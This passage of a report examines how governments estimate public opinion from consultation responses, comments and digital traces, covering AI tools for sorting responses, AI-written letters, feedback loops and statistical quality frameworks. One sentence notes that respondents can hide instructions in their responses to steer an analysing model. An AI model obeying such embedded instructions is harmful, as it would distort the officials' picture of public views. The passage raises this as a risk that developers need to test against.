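The department's consultation on driving tests had about 25,600 responses per question, so 0.1% of respondents would be about 26 people. Officials would probably see none of their responses in the sample.

To reduce this risk, the department's tool also produces a list of rare points, called golden insights. Officials kept 92% of its suggestions in live use, which shows that they found them relevant, but they had no complete list to check how many rare points the tool missed. In the blind test, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, but the test did not separate rare themes from common ones.

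Errors in the first step carry over into the third, because a model can't assign a response to a theme that isn't on the list. The blind F1 score of 0.75 doesn't reflect these errors, because the tool used a list of themes that people had written. In research by Francis and colleagues, which the department cites, models had to use their own themes, and the best F1 score was 0.45.

It would help if the model could flag uncertain answers. The department looked for such a signal in the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, but these were always close to 100%, even when reviewers thought the answer was wrong.

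### Majority, fluent and early views

Officials may also ask a model to write a summary, which could favour views that are common, well expressed or near the start of the file. The British evaluations tested themes and labels, not written summaries, so they provide only indirect evidence of these biases.

A model that condenses a long list of themes has to merge some, and a minority's concern can disappear into a broader theme. In Scotland, Consult produced one theme for all "protected characteristics", the traits covered by equality law, such as age, race and disability. Officials split it into a separate theme for each characteristic. A summary based on the original theme could have reported concern about equality without mentioning disabled people.

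There is little sign so far that Consult and the transport tool work better for fluent writers. The Department for Transport compared F1 scores across groups among about 1,200 paid participants, and the score was only 0.01 lower for those whose main language was not English, a gap that could be due to chance. But everyone in the test was used to completing online surveys, and only seven people had no formal qualifications. In the benefits evaluation, Consult performed equally well for disabled and non-disabled respondents, and reviewers found a missing theme in 4.4% of responses from each group.

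The department cites a 2025 study in which Ashwin and colleagues used language models to label interviews. The models' errors were related to the interviewee's characteristics, but the pattern varied between models and topics, so an agency has to check each consultation separately.

The order of responses can affect a summary because language models can overlook material in the middle of a long document. The transport tool reduces this risk by shuffling the responses, analysing them several times and combining the results. An official who pastes 500 responses into an ordinary chatbot lacks this protection, but can reverse the order and ask again. If the main points change, the summary partly reflects the order of the file.

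People can also hide instructions to the model in their responses to influence its analysis, so developers need to test their tools against this.

### Accurate counts of an unrepresentative group

None of these scores measures whether the responses are genuine or represent the public, so even with a perfect F1 score, the Scottish table would not have shown what Scots think. About 41% of respondents worked in the cosmetic procedures industry or represented it, a far higher share than in Scotland's population. That is reasonable for a consultation, since the new rules would affect these businesses most.

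Accurate sorting can make a misleading result more convincing. If an organised campaign or fake responses got past earlier checks, the tool would sort their arguments correctly and rank them near the top.

The transport tool reports a confidence interval for each theme, which could add to the false precision. The interval shows how much the figure might vary if a different but comparable set of people had responded. For a theme in 10% of 25,600 responses, it would be about 0.4 percentage points either way. The interval doesn't account for selection bias or the tool's labelling errors. The department warns against reading the share of responses with a given theme as the share of the public holding that view. In its guidance, it prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

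### AI and public comments in the United States

In the United States, mistakes in reading responses can also make a new rule unlawful. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, says that the CDC uses a generative model to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and sentiment. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that the EPA's use of AI appeared to lag behind its announced plans.

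Agencies have a good practical case for using AI to sort and summarise comments. A few proposals attract hundreds of thousands of comments, many of them copies, and staff who read every copy have less time for the rest. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan called for wider use of AI to serve the public more efficiently. Supporters also expect AI to strengthen agencies' technical capacity and make it easier for the public to take part, according to a summary of their views in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The British tests give the case for AI some support, since people who sort responses by hand also disagree and make mistakes.

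Federal agencies must do more than tally comments correctly. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how they make rules, requires them to consider the public's feedback and respond to significant comments, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026), a guide for people who may want to challenge a rule in court, notes that an agency's failure to account for points in comments can be enough to invalidate a rule.

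A sentiment label can be correct and still omit the point that the agency has to answer. Suppose a hospital supports a rule on reporting infections but says that the deadline falls before its laboratory can return results. "Supports" is the right label, but an official who sees only the label won't learn that the deadline is unworkable. The agency may lose in court if it never responds to this objection, whether a person or a model overlooked it.

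Sentiment counts can be misleading too. In the earlier test of Consult, the model and the human reviewers each agreed with the senior adviser about 85% of the time on whether a response was for or against. If a tool mistook 15% of the comments on each side for the opposite view, 80% opposition to a rule would appear as 71% (0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 20%).

Some lawyers object to relying on AI even when it finds every significant point. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* discusses what role humans must play in making rules, given that the law requires agencies to consider comments and explain their decisions. An official who can't tell why a model treated a comment as unimportant may struggle to show that the agency considered it. But agencies have always relied on staff to sort comments for the final decision-makers. An agency can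 defend its decision more easily if AI groups the comments and officials read the distinctive ones than if AI also decides which comments deserve an answer.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these an agency has done. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) presents law professor Bridget Dooling's argument, which points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI to write specific rules, so people who might sue over improper use lack the information to do so. The same gap exists for comments. Student Defense (2025), a legal group that represents students, sued the Education Department in October 2025 to find out how far it had used AI in making rules. The group alleged that the department had used AI to review comments and respond to them.

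An agency could settle much of this by publishing a record of its review with the final rule. The record would name the tool, list the themes and show which comments officials read themselves. It would also report what officials found when they checked a random sample of the comments the tool had marked as containing nothing new. If they found substantive points in that sample, they would need to read more of the comments before finishing the rule.

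## What happens when officials act on a wrong estimate

Officials sometimes catch a wrong estimate before they act on it. In the UK's vaping consultation, for example, the health department found fake responses and removed them before ministers made their decision. But other officials may not realize that they have received fake responses.

### Whether officials are misled

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would treat AI-written letters differently from human ones. According to their Brookings account, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students first wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by the students and some by GPT-3,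 to about 7,200 legislators. They used replies as a measure of credibility because they assumed that a busy office would ignore an obviously robotic email.

The overall reply rate was about two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. On education, the AI emails did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. They did worse on the other three issues, but only by about four points.

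GPT-3 made mistakes that a current model would rarely make. In one email it introduced the writer as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter", and at least one legislator became suspicious. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look out for letters with no details about the district, but AI models can now easily add them.

A reply doesn't show that a letter changed anyone's mind. Some offices may answer every email, and the experiment did not measure what legislators came to believe about their districts or how they voted. However, *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) cites field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed legislators' votes.

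Broockman and Skovron found that politicians can badly misjudge public opinion even without AI. In October 2014 they asked more than 1,800 state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, then compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 Americans.

| Policy | Average support in the districts | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
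| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% |

On every policy, politicians thought their districts were more conservative than the survey indicated. Both parties made this error, Republicans more than Democrats. Most of the estimates were too far to the right, but the politicians knew a good deal about their districts, since they estimated higher support where real support was higher.

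Differences in who contacts politicians may partly explain this one-sided error. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House to express an opinion, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. Meng uses ρ for this correlation between holding an opinion and expressing it. In earlier decades, when the two parties' supporters contacted politicians at more similar rates, politicians did not appear to make the same error. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive.

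Only about a fifth of the candidates answered, and the comparison assumes the survey is accurate. People who endorse background checks in a survey might change their minds during a campaign against the policy. These problems could affect the smaller gaps in the table but are unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points. The direction of the error may have changed since 2014, because it depends on which side is more active.

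Officials also project their own views onto the public. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by Alexander Furnas, who found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all assume the public agrees with them more than it does. An official who expects agreement has little reason to question a dashboard that shows it. In another study, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how many financial struggles their constituents face, but that correcting this belief did not change their opinions. A more accurate estimate may therefore not change a decision.

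### A picture of a broken bridge

Synthetic content can also mislead officials about what needs repair. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England. A picture that appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, then spread on social media. Misbar (2025), a fact-checking site, reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at half past midnight and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge.

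Engineers found the bridge intact. The stoppage of about an hour and a half delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News (2025). Two weeks later, when the law firm CMS published *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), nobody had verified where the picture came from, so it was only suspected of being AI-generated.

Network Rail acted on false information, but its decision was sound. The minister Lord Hendy told Parliament in a written answer (Department for Transport, *Railways*, 2025) that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. For such reports, staff stop trains and inspect the site while colleagues check driver reports, cameras and monitoring systems.

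A simple calculation explains why the railway should act on weak evidence. Let p be the probability that the report is true, L the loss if trains run over a damaged bridge, and S the cost of stopping them needlessly. Stopping is worthwhile when:

p > S / L

If a needless stop costs £50,000 and an accident would cost £50 million, the railway should stop its trains whenever the chance of real damage exceeds one in a thousand. This low threshold makes hoaxes effective. A hundred hoaxes a year would cost £5 million, but ignoring pictures of damage to save that money would be dangerous. Faster checks, using more cameras on bridges, for example, would reduce the cost without making the railway less cautious.

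The railway could also settle the question in 90 minutes by inspecting the bridge, but an official who reads that 60% of residents oppose a road charge has nothing comparable to check.

### Predictions that change what they predict

When officials act on an estimate about people, they may change how those people behave, and so change the data for the next estimate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions with this effect performative. In their example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts light traffic on a road and so draws drivers to it.

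Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the mathematics with a biased coin, but a bus service works just as well. Suppose a council runs more buses when it forecasts higher demand, and more buses attract more passengers:

share of residents who use the bus = 0.6 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

When the forecast is a neutral 50%, 60% of residents use the bus. The council sees this and forecasts 60% for the next year, so it runs more buses, and 62% of residents use them. A forecast of 62% then leads to 62.4%, and the figures settle at 62.5%, where the forecast and the result agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce would leave it unchanged.

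"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining leads to a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the slope of the model's error function. γ measures how sharply that function curves, which determines how precisely the data identify the best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bus example, each round cuts the distance to a fifth. If every extra point in the forecast raised bus use by more than one point, the forecasts would move further from the stable value with each round.

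A stable model may be a poor guide to what people wanted at the start. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data officials collect at those points never contradict the model. Bus use is 62.5%, and 2.5 percentage points of that came from the council acting on its own forecast.

A model can even score better by changing people's behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, than by describing it correctly. If the council forecast that 66.7% of residents would use the bus, 63.3% would do so. The forecast would be more than three points too high, yet its average squared error across individual residents would be slightly lower than at the stable point, because choices are easier to predict when more people make the same one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always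 possible, however predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A minister therefore can't conclude that a forecast did no harm because it was accurate.

Even when nobody changes their behaviour, retraining can also fail if officials see results only for the cases they selected. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the right answer as its settings allow. The paper suggests assuming the worst plausible outcome for rejected applicants, within limits based on what the lender already knows. In its lending experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing every applicant's outcome.

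### How complaints attract inspectors and inspectors attract complaints

Governments face the same problem when they send staff to look for trouble and use what the staff find to decide where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer who covers two areas. The more crimes the records show for an area, the more likely the officer is to go there, and the officer adds any crime found there to the records. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, every visit in the model eventually goes to the second area. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would have given the first area 48% of them.

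Residents' own crime reports weaken this effect but do not remove it. Under the researchers' formula, the first area would get about 38% of visits if these reports made up a tenth of the weighting, and 46% if they made up half. This assumes that residents report crimes at the same rate whether or not an officer comes.

Evidence from street repairs suggests that people may be less likely to report problems again when officials don't fix the first one promptly. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto analysed 399,364 reports from 2007 to 2013 on FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems to councils. They estimate that 18.2% of users sent another report if their first problem was fixed within 35 days, compared with 11.6% if it was not. To avoid measuring users' enthusiasm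 for the site instead, they left out those who had marked their own problem as fixed. They also adjusted for the council, the date and whether the user had attached a photo, but they do not claim to have proved that repairs cause people to report more. Repairs were more weakly related to the total number of reports over the following year.

Complaint counts could mislead a city about where to send inspectors. Suppose two districts each have 400 new street problems a year, but residents of district A report more of them. Each year, the city sends eight of its ten inspectors to whichever district complained more that year. In each district, residents see the inspectors at work and file five more complaints per inspector the next year, but the district also loses 20 complaints a year as people move away or give up.

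| Year | Complaints from A | Complaints from B | Inspectors in A | Inspectors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 140 | 70 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 160 | 60 | 8 | 2 |

By the third year, A appears to have nearly three times as many problems as B, although each still has 400. The city's rule seems to work better every year because A keeps producing more complaints, as expected. The gap would have stayed at 40 complaints if the city had divided its inspectors equally, and would have grown to 62 instead of 100 if it had divided them in proportion to complaints.

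The loop can also correct itself. If the inspectors in A get most of its problems permanently fixed, residents have less to report, complaints fall and the inspectors move to B. The example excludes this by giving both districts 400 new problems every year. A real city has to find out which effect is stronger, and it can't do that from complaint totals alone. Since some neighbourhoods report the same problem much more slowly than others, a city can also interpret similar totals differently depending on the neighbourhood. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017), a study of New York's complaints line, notes that a high complaint rate in an under-reporting neighbourhood may indicate a more pressing problem than a similar rate elsewhere.

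### Which mistakes officials can undo

If a dashboard misidentifies the public's main concern, officials can correct it before the next meeting, provided they have not yet acted on it. But a person who is wrongly refused a benefit goes without money at once. ACUS, the US federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, opened an inquiry into such decisions with *Frontline Decision Making in the Adjudication of Applications; Request for Comments* (2026). The notice explains that an agency often makes its initial decision from an application and supporting documents, before any hearing. A family may lose its home before it wins a hearing months later, even if it then gets the money it was owed.

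A city-wide estimate of poverty can be exactly right even if the model misclassifies households, as long as it wrongly counts one better-off household as poor for each poor household it overlooks. But if officials use those classifications to distribute aid, the overlooked households get nothing.

Officials can sort possible uses of an estimate by whether they could reverse the decision and whether it singles anyone out:

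| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Singles nobody out | Choosing questions for a focus group | Closing a library or changing a law |
| Singles people out | Writing to families who may qualify for a benefit | Refusing or stopping a benefit |

An estimate from digital traces may be enough for choosing a focus group's questions, since participants will soon show which ones are pointless. Officials need stronger evidence before closing a library, because a mistaken closure may be permanent once the staff have left and the building has been sold.

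If New Jersey invites a family to apply for benefits and the family doesn't qualify, the state has wasted a letter. If it used the same model to stop payments, a mistake could cause serious harm. A model can therefore be accurate enough for choosing whom to invite but not for choosing whose payments to stop. Even if the state uses the model only for invitations, eligible families that the model misses receive no letter and may never find out that they qualify.

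Whether a government can justify acting on an imperfect estimate also depends on its alternatives. Togo's government could justify using its phone-based model for urgent payments because its other options would have missed even more poor people, especially if those the model missed could still apply another way. That justification would not have held if the government had had a reliable income register.

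Small reversible decisions can also add up. The city with ten inspectors could change its allocation in any year, but after three years of neglect, district B may need expensive repairs and its residents may have given up complaining.

### Why a consultation is not a vote

Consultations often come before decisions that are hard to reverse, so it matters how officials use the totals. In the US, *Commenter's Checklist*, a guide from Regulations.gov, says, "The comment process is not a vote". Administrative law requires agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments, according to ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). Agencies have to respond to distinct arguments, not to every comment. *Writing Adverse Comments* adds that an agency need not give an argument more weight because many people made it, which is why mass form letters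 seldom matter in later court cases.

British courts apply the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case against Brent council in London. A public body must consult while its plans are still open to change, give people enough information and time to respond, and consider their responses conscientiously. If it does so, it may lawfully decide against the view of most respondents. Government reports on consultations still often give percentages for and against, which readers can easily mistake for election results.

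Some advocates think that dismissing the number of comments goes too far. The US statute invites "data, views, or arguments", and the Center for Progressive Reform argues that people's views and preferences are therefore often relevant, though nobody thinks rulemaking could be a plebiscite. In 2021, as ACUS drafted its recommendation, the campaign group Free Press warned agencies not to treat comments from large numbers of real people the way they treat fraudulent comments.

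The best argument for counting messages is that their number can indicate how strongly people feel. Suppose a rule would save 9,000 households £10 each and cost 1,000 others £200 each. If people judged it only by their own finances, a poll with a single yes-or-no question would find 90% in favour, even though the total losses of £200,000 would be more than twice the total gains of £90,000. A thousand angry letters would alert officials to the larger losses.

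The number of letters officials receive depends partly on how well each side is organised. Broockman and Skovron describe a strategy memo from a conservative group that opposed Barack Obama's programme in 2009. The group aimed to "pack the hall" at its representative's public meeting and recommended making representatives feel that a majority was against the programme. The people in the hall were real and presumably meant what they said, but their number reflected the group's planning as well as local feeling. Chatbots make the volume of mail an even weaker sign of public opinion, because each letter takes less effort to write. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators pay less attention to the volume of mail and rely more on polls and town meetings. Polls would help, but town meetings can be as misleading as mail because groups can organise attendance too.

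How much weight a count deserves also depends on the question. Ten thousand letters can't change how much stress an aircraft part will bear, but they are more relevant to whether the government should allow hunting in a public forest, because that decision depends partly on what people value. Even then, officials can learn more by asking who wrote and what they stand to lose than by comparing totals. The recommendation that ACUS adopted makes this easier by advising agencies to use software that removes duplicates and to encourage organisers to send one comment with many signatures. Officials can then see how many people signed without reading the same letter thousands of times.

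## What official-statistics standards demand of trace-based estimates

A minister who receives an unemployment rate usually can't check it, and the government has an interest in a low one. Statistical offices therefore work under quality frameworks, which are published standards for judging their data, methods and outputs. Estimates based on posts or consultation responses raise the same problem, but the people who produce them often work under no such framework.

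Official figures get much of their credibility from professional independence. A minister who could choose the method or the release date could shape the result without falsifying anything. Published methods let outsiders look for mistakes, and users can see from a stated margin of error which changes are too small to act on. A revision policy fixes in advance when and how an office will correct its figures, so nobody can time a correction to suit the government. For example, users of preliminary US jobs figures can allow for revisions because the agency makes them the same way every year.

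### The European Code of Practice

The EU's standards are in the European Statistics Code of Practice, which dates from 2005. The Code has 16 principles and 84 more detailed indicators, according to STATEC's *Celebrating 20 years of the European Statistics Code of Practice*, from Luxembourg's statistical office. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and its national counterparts have all committed to following it. Insee's *The European Statistics Code of Practice*, from the French statistical office, sorts the principles into three groups:

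| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Institution | Professional independence; coordination and cooperation; mandate for data collection and access to data; adequate resources; commitment to quality; confidentiality and data protection; impartiality and objectivity |
| Process | Sound methodology; appropriate statistical procedures; limited burden on respondents; cost-effectiveness |
| Output | Relevance; accuracy and reliability; timeliness and punctuality; coherence and comparability; accessibility and clarity |

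If the city planning a road charge wanted its index of social media posts to meet the Code, the first group of principles would bar the mayor's office from changing the search terms after seeing the result. Under the second, analysts would have to test the method before relying on it and follow a published procedure for revisions. Under the third, they would have to document the errors, including those caused by residents who never post, and explain any break in the figures after a change to the platform. Relevance would probably be the hardest requirement to meet, because even a carefully produced index of tone might not measure how many residents support the charge.

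The Code has a legal basis in Article 11 of the EU's law on European statistics (Statistics Austria, *European statistics code of practice*). In practice it depends mainly on self-assessment, peer review and publicity, so an office that falls short risks embarrassment more than punishment. An independent advisory board monitors how well offices follow the Code, and ESGAB (2025) is its seventeenth annual report to the European Parliament and the Council.

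American federal agencies have a similar framework, which the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a group of experts from across government, published in 2020. It places 11 dimensions of data quality under three headings:

- Utility: relevance, accessibility, timeliness, punctuality and granularity, which means the level of detail.
- Objectivity: accuracy and reliability, and coherence.
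- Integrity: scientific integrity, credibility, computer and physical security, and confidentiality.

Separating these dimensions helps officials see what they gain and lose by using traces. Phone records may be timelier and more granular than a national survey, since they can describe a single district as it was last week, but less accurate. A supplier who advertises only timeliness and granularity leaves out accuracy, which matters most for many decisions.

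### Judging the algorithm

These frameworks mainly judge finished statistics, but an algorithm often does an intermediate job, such as sorting answers to an open question. Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022) wrote the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms to cover such jobs, and they intend offices to use it alongside the existing frameworks. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) reprints it in full in its handbook *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022). The framework's five dimensions are accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness.

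Accuracy means closeness to the true value. The framework separates the accuracy of individual labels from that of the population estimate, so a supplier's claim that software labels 90% of posts correctly is little evidence of how close the final figure is to public opinion. Test scores also apply only to new data produced in the same way as the test data, so analysts have to keep monitoring a model and retrain it when patterns change. In a chapter on data cleaning, UNECE says machine learning is useful only if it is better than both the current method and simpler statistical ones. Google Flu Trends would have failed that test, because a projection from old official figures was more accurate.

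Explainability is how well a person can understand how a model's inputs lead to its output. It matters because a model can be right for the wrong reason. UNECE describes a system for predicting pneumonia risk from X-ray images that had learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine. Doctors used portable machines for patients in critical condition, so machine type predicted risk only as long as doctors kept to that practice. A flu model that relies on searches about high school basketball has the same weakness.

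Analysts can look for such shortcuts by shuffling one input at a time. If the model's error jumps when they randomly reassign the weekly counts of basketball searches, the model depends on those searches. An official can see that this is a bad sign without following the mathematics. But the test requires access to the inputs, which outsiders did not have for Google Flu Trends because Google never published its search terms.

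Under the framework, offices should meet two of the three forms of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility means that someone else can get the same result from the same data and procedure. Offices often can't publish confidential records, so the framework suggests that a colleague independent of the original analyst repeat the work. Inferential reproducibility means that other reasonable methods lead to essentially the same conclusion. The link between "jobs" tweets and consumer confidence failed this test because it disappeared under a different formula for mood.

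The framework leaves out the third form, repeating the study with new data, because offices can't feasibly collect new data just to confirm a finding. That reason is weaker for digital traces. New posts and searches arrive every day, so an agency that still has access to them can easily run the same method on next month's data. It should, because many early successes with traces did not last.

Timeliness includes the time needed to develop a method and process the data, as well as the delay before publication. A simulated poll that runs in ten minutes may still be slow if the agency first needs three months to test it.

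Cost-effectiveness, which the framework defines as accuracy per unit of cost, can mislead an official who looks at it alone. Suppose a £20,000 poll has a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, and a £1,000 sentiment index has a typical error of five points. If accuracy is 1 divided by the mean squared error, the poll scores 0.39 and the index 0.04. Per £1,000, the poll scores 0.02 and the index still scores 0.04, so the index is twice as cost-effective. Yet the index is useless to a city where support is between 48% and 52%. Before comparing costs, the official has to decide how much error is acceptable for the decision.

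### Fairness and robustness

A method can meet all five standards on average and still serve some groups badly. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, argue that fairness should be a separate quality dimension. For statistical offices, they favour comparing error rates between groups, since an office usually can't know what decisions others will base on its data. They also add robustness, which they treat, like reproducibility, as part of reliability. A road-charge index that was accurate for commuters but 15 points off for disabled drivers would fail the fairness test even if disabled drivers were too few to affect the total.

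UNECE's separate framework for responsible AI, summarised in The Living Library's *Responsible AI for official statistics framework*, also includes fairness among its key principles, along with accountability, transparency and validity. Accountability fills a gap in the algorithm framework, which describes the qualities of a good method but doesn't cover who is responsible when a method fails. When a policy team buys a dashboard, the supplier may blame the platform's data for errors while the team blames the supplier. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK statistics regulator, addresses this in its *Guidance for Models* (2022), which includes the question of whether roles and responsibilities are clear.

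### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The current edition of the European Code dates from 2017 and has not been updated for AI. At an anniversary event in November 2025, a panel discussed how the Code should account for AI and new kinds of data. Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Mariana Kotzeva, the office's director-general, called for urgent reflection before an upcoming revision. The heads of Europe's statistical offices met in Luxembourg on 5 February 2026 to discuss AI. Statistics Poland's *AI in official statistics* (2026) describes a growing need for a common approach, including on data quality and comparability.

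The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) amended the rules for European statistics, partly to give statistical offices access to data that companies hold. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)402* (2024) reproduces the new articles. An office may require a company to provide data free of charge if the data are strictly necessary for European statistics and the office can't get them another way, or if using them would greatly reduce the reporting burden on businesses. Most small companies are exempt.

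This could help with one cause of undetected drift, the loss of access to a platform's data. But the Commission can fine a company that refuses Eurostat at most €25,000, or €50,000 for a repeat within three years. A company with annual revenue of €10 billion takes in €50,000 in less than three minutes. Member states enforce requests made by their own statistical offices, so penalties for refusing those may differ. Requests should normally concern non-personal data, which suits weekly search totals better than individual posts.

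Only statistical offices may use these powers to request data. They may use the data only for statistics and may not pass it outside the European Statistical System without the company's consent. A ministry therefore can't use these powers to build its own opinion dashboard. The regulation's preamble adds that nobody should use personal data processed for official statistics to support a decision about a particular person. For instance, a European government could not use phone records that its statistical office had obtained this way to choose who receives cash, as Togo did under its own arrangement.

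The same law created the label "statistics under development" for figures that do not yet meet all the usual quality criteria. Eurostat must clearly mark its own figures of this kind, and the preamble calls for open information about their quality. *Experimental statistics*, from Catalonia's statistical institute, Idescat, uses a similar label for figures whose quality, stability or coverage is not yet mature.

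Eurostat labels its online job advertisement rate, which relies on digital traces, as experimental. Software collects adverts from hundreds of websites and sorts them by occupation, and statisticians combine the results with employee numbers from the EU's labour force survey. The survey makes the adverts easier to interpret, because a region with 500 adverts for nurses and 5,000 employed nurses probably has a more serious shortage than one with 500 adverts and 50,000 nurses. The rate can still miss jobs that employers fill by word of mouth.

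An "experimental" label could become a permanent excuse for weak figures, so Moldova's National Bureau of Statistics rules out its long-term use. The bureau's *Experimental statistics* lists three possible outcomes of a trial: the office can adopt the figures as official statistics, stop producing them, or continue development and publish its plans for further tests. Policy teams could copy this rule by giving every experimental dashboard an end date.

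Statistical offices also have to consider what happens to their figures after publication. The OECD argues that quality now depends on every step between producer and user, because a chatbot may pass on a figure without its date, method or later revision. It cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. A chatbot might similarly repeat a withdrawn statistic without mentioning the withdrawal, though the study did not test this.

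Some offices have begun to test their communication on simulated users, and the OECD warns that "a model of the public is not the public". It considers simulation reliable for exploration but not for representing the public. Schenk and Kern similarly think chatbots could simulate respondents to find problems in a draft questionnaire, but they are sceptical of using them to replace survey answers, particularly given the quality that users expect from official data.

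### Four estimates compared

The standards let readers compare estimates that otherwise have little in common. The ratings here are judgements about typical examples, and a carefully built estimate of any of the four types could rate higher.

| | Search-based nowcast | Consultation count | Social media sentiment index | Simulated poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Partial: many people search, but not everyone affected | Poor: people decide for themselves whether to respond | Poor: few residents post about any one policy | None: nobody in the target population answers |
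| Accuracy | Partial: regular official figures reveal the error | Good for counting responses, poor for estimating opinion | Poor: tone is a weak measure of support | Mixed: good on questions pollsters often ask, poor on new ones |
| Comparability over time | Poor: search engines and habits change | Poor: questions and respondents differ each time | Poor: users leave and platforms change their rules | Partial: a fixed model gives consistent but increasingly dated answers |
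| Reproducibility | Partial: possible only with the search terms and saved data | Good: others can recount published responses | Partial: posts disappear and results depend on the formula | Partial: an agency can save its prompts, but suppliers withdraw models |
| Resistance to manipulation | Partial: news coverage or known search terms can distort it | Poor: one campaign can outnumber everyone else | Poor: fake accounts are cheap | Partial: nobody can submit fake answers, but analysts can choose a flattering version |

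A nowcast with a regular benchmark is the strongest candidate for the "under development" label, because the office will learn how inaccurate the nowcast is. The office may never get that evidence for a sentiment index about a local policy, even after a long trial.

The consultation count has the widest gap between its ratings, and the gap depends on how officials describe the count. If they write "Of 27,921 responses, 79.6% of those that answered the question supported restrictions", others can check the statement against the responses. The same data can't establish that "Eight in ten people support restrictions", because that is a claim about the public. Officials can fix this accuracy problem just by rewording the sentence.

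### Fake submissions and AI-written text

The frameworks offer less protection against deliberate deception. The European Code requires offices to validate their source data but does not mention organised fakes or AI-written responses. Under integrity, the American framework includes protection against falsification, mainly by people who gain unauthorised access to data, but someone can send 10,000 fake responses through a public form without such access.

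UNECE states that its algorithm framework does not address data explicitly and that all its quality measures are conditional on the data available. A sorting tool could therefore score well on every dimension even if a bot had produced the content it sorted. The framework does mention adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it. But it presents them as a way to understand and strengthen a model, not as something to expect in the data a statistical office receives.

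Schenk and Kern extend the framework to data. They describe bias from past discrimination, poor measures and unrepresentative samples, all of which can arise without any attempt to deceive. UNECE's principles for responsible AI cover how statistical offices use AI, not how members of the public, companies or attackers use it to write to them.

Statistical offices have had less reason to worry about fakes because random sampling provides some protection. Suppose a campaign has 10,000 committed members in a city of a million adults. If they all respond to a consultation that attracts 2,000 other people, they make up 83% of the responses. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about ten of them, or 1%.

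Low response rates weaken this protection only slightly. If the city invites 4,000 adults at random, and every campaign member replies but only a quarter of other residents do, the campaign would account for about 40 of 1,030 replies, or 4%. Fabricating people wouldn't help the campaign, because the city chooses whom to invite. An office that replaces its sample with open submissions or posts loses this protection and needs another. At the least, it should publish how many submissions it removed, how it identified them and how many undetected fakes would reverse the result.

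### Estimates made outside statistical offices

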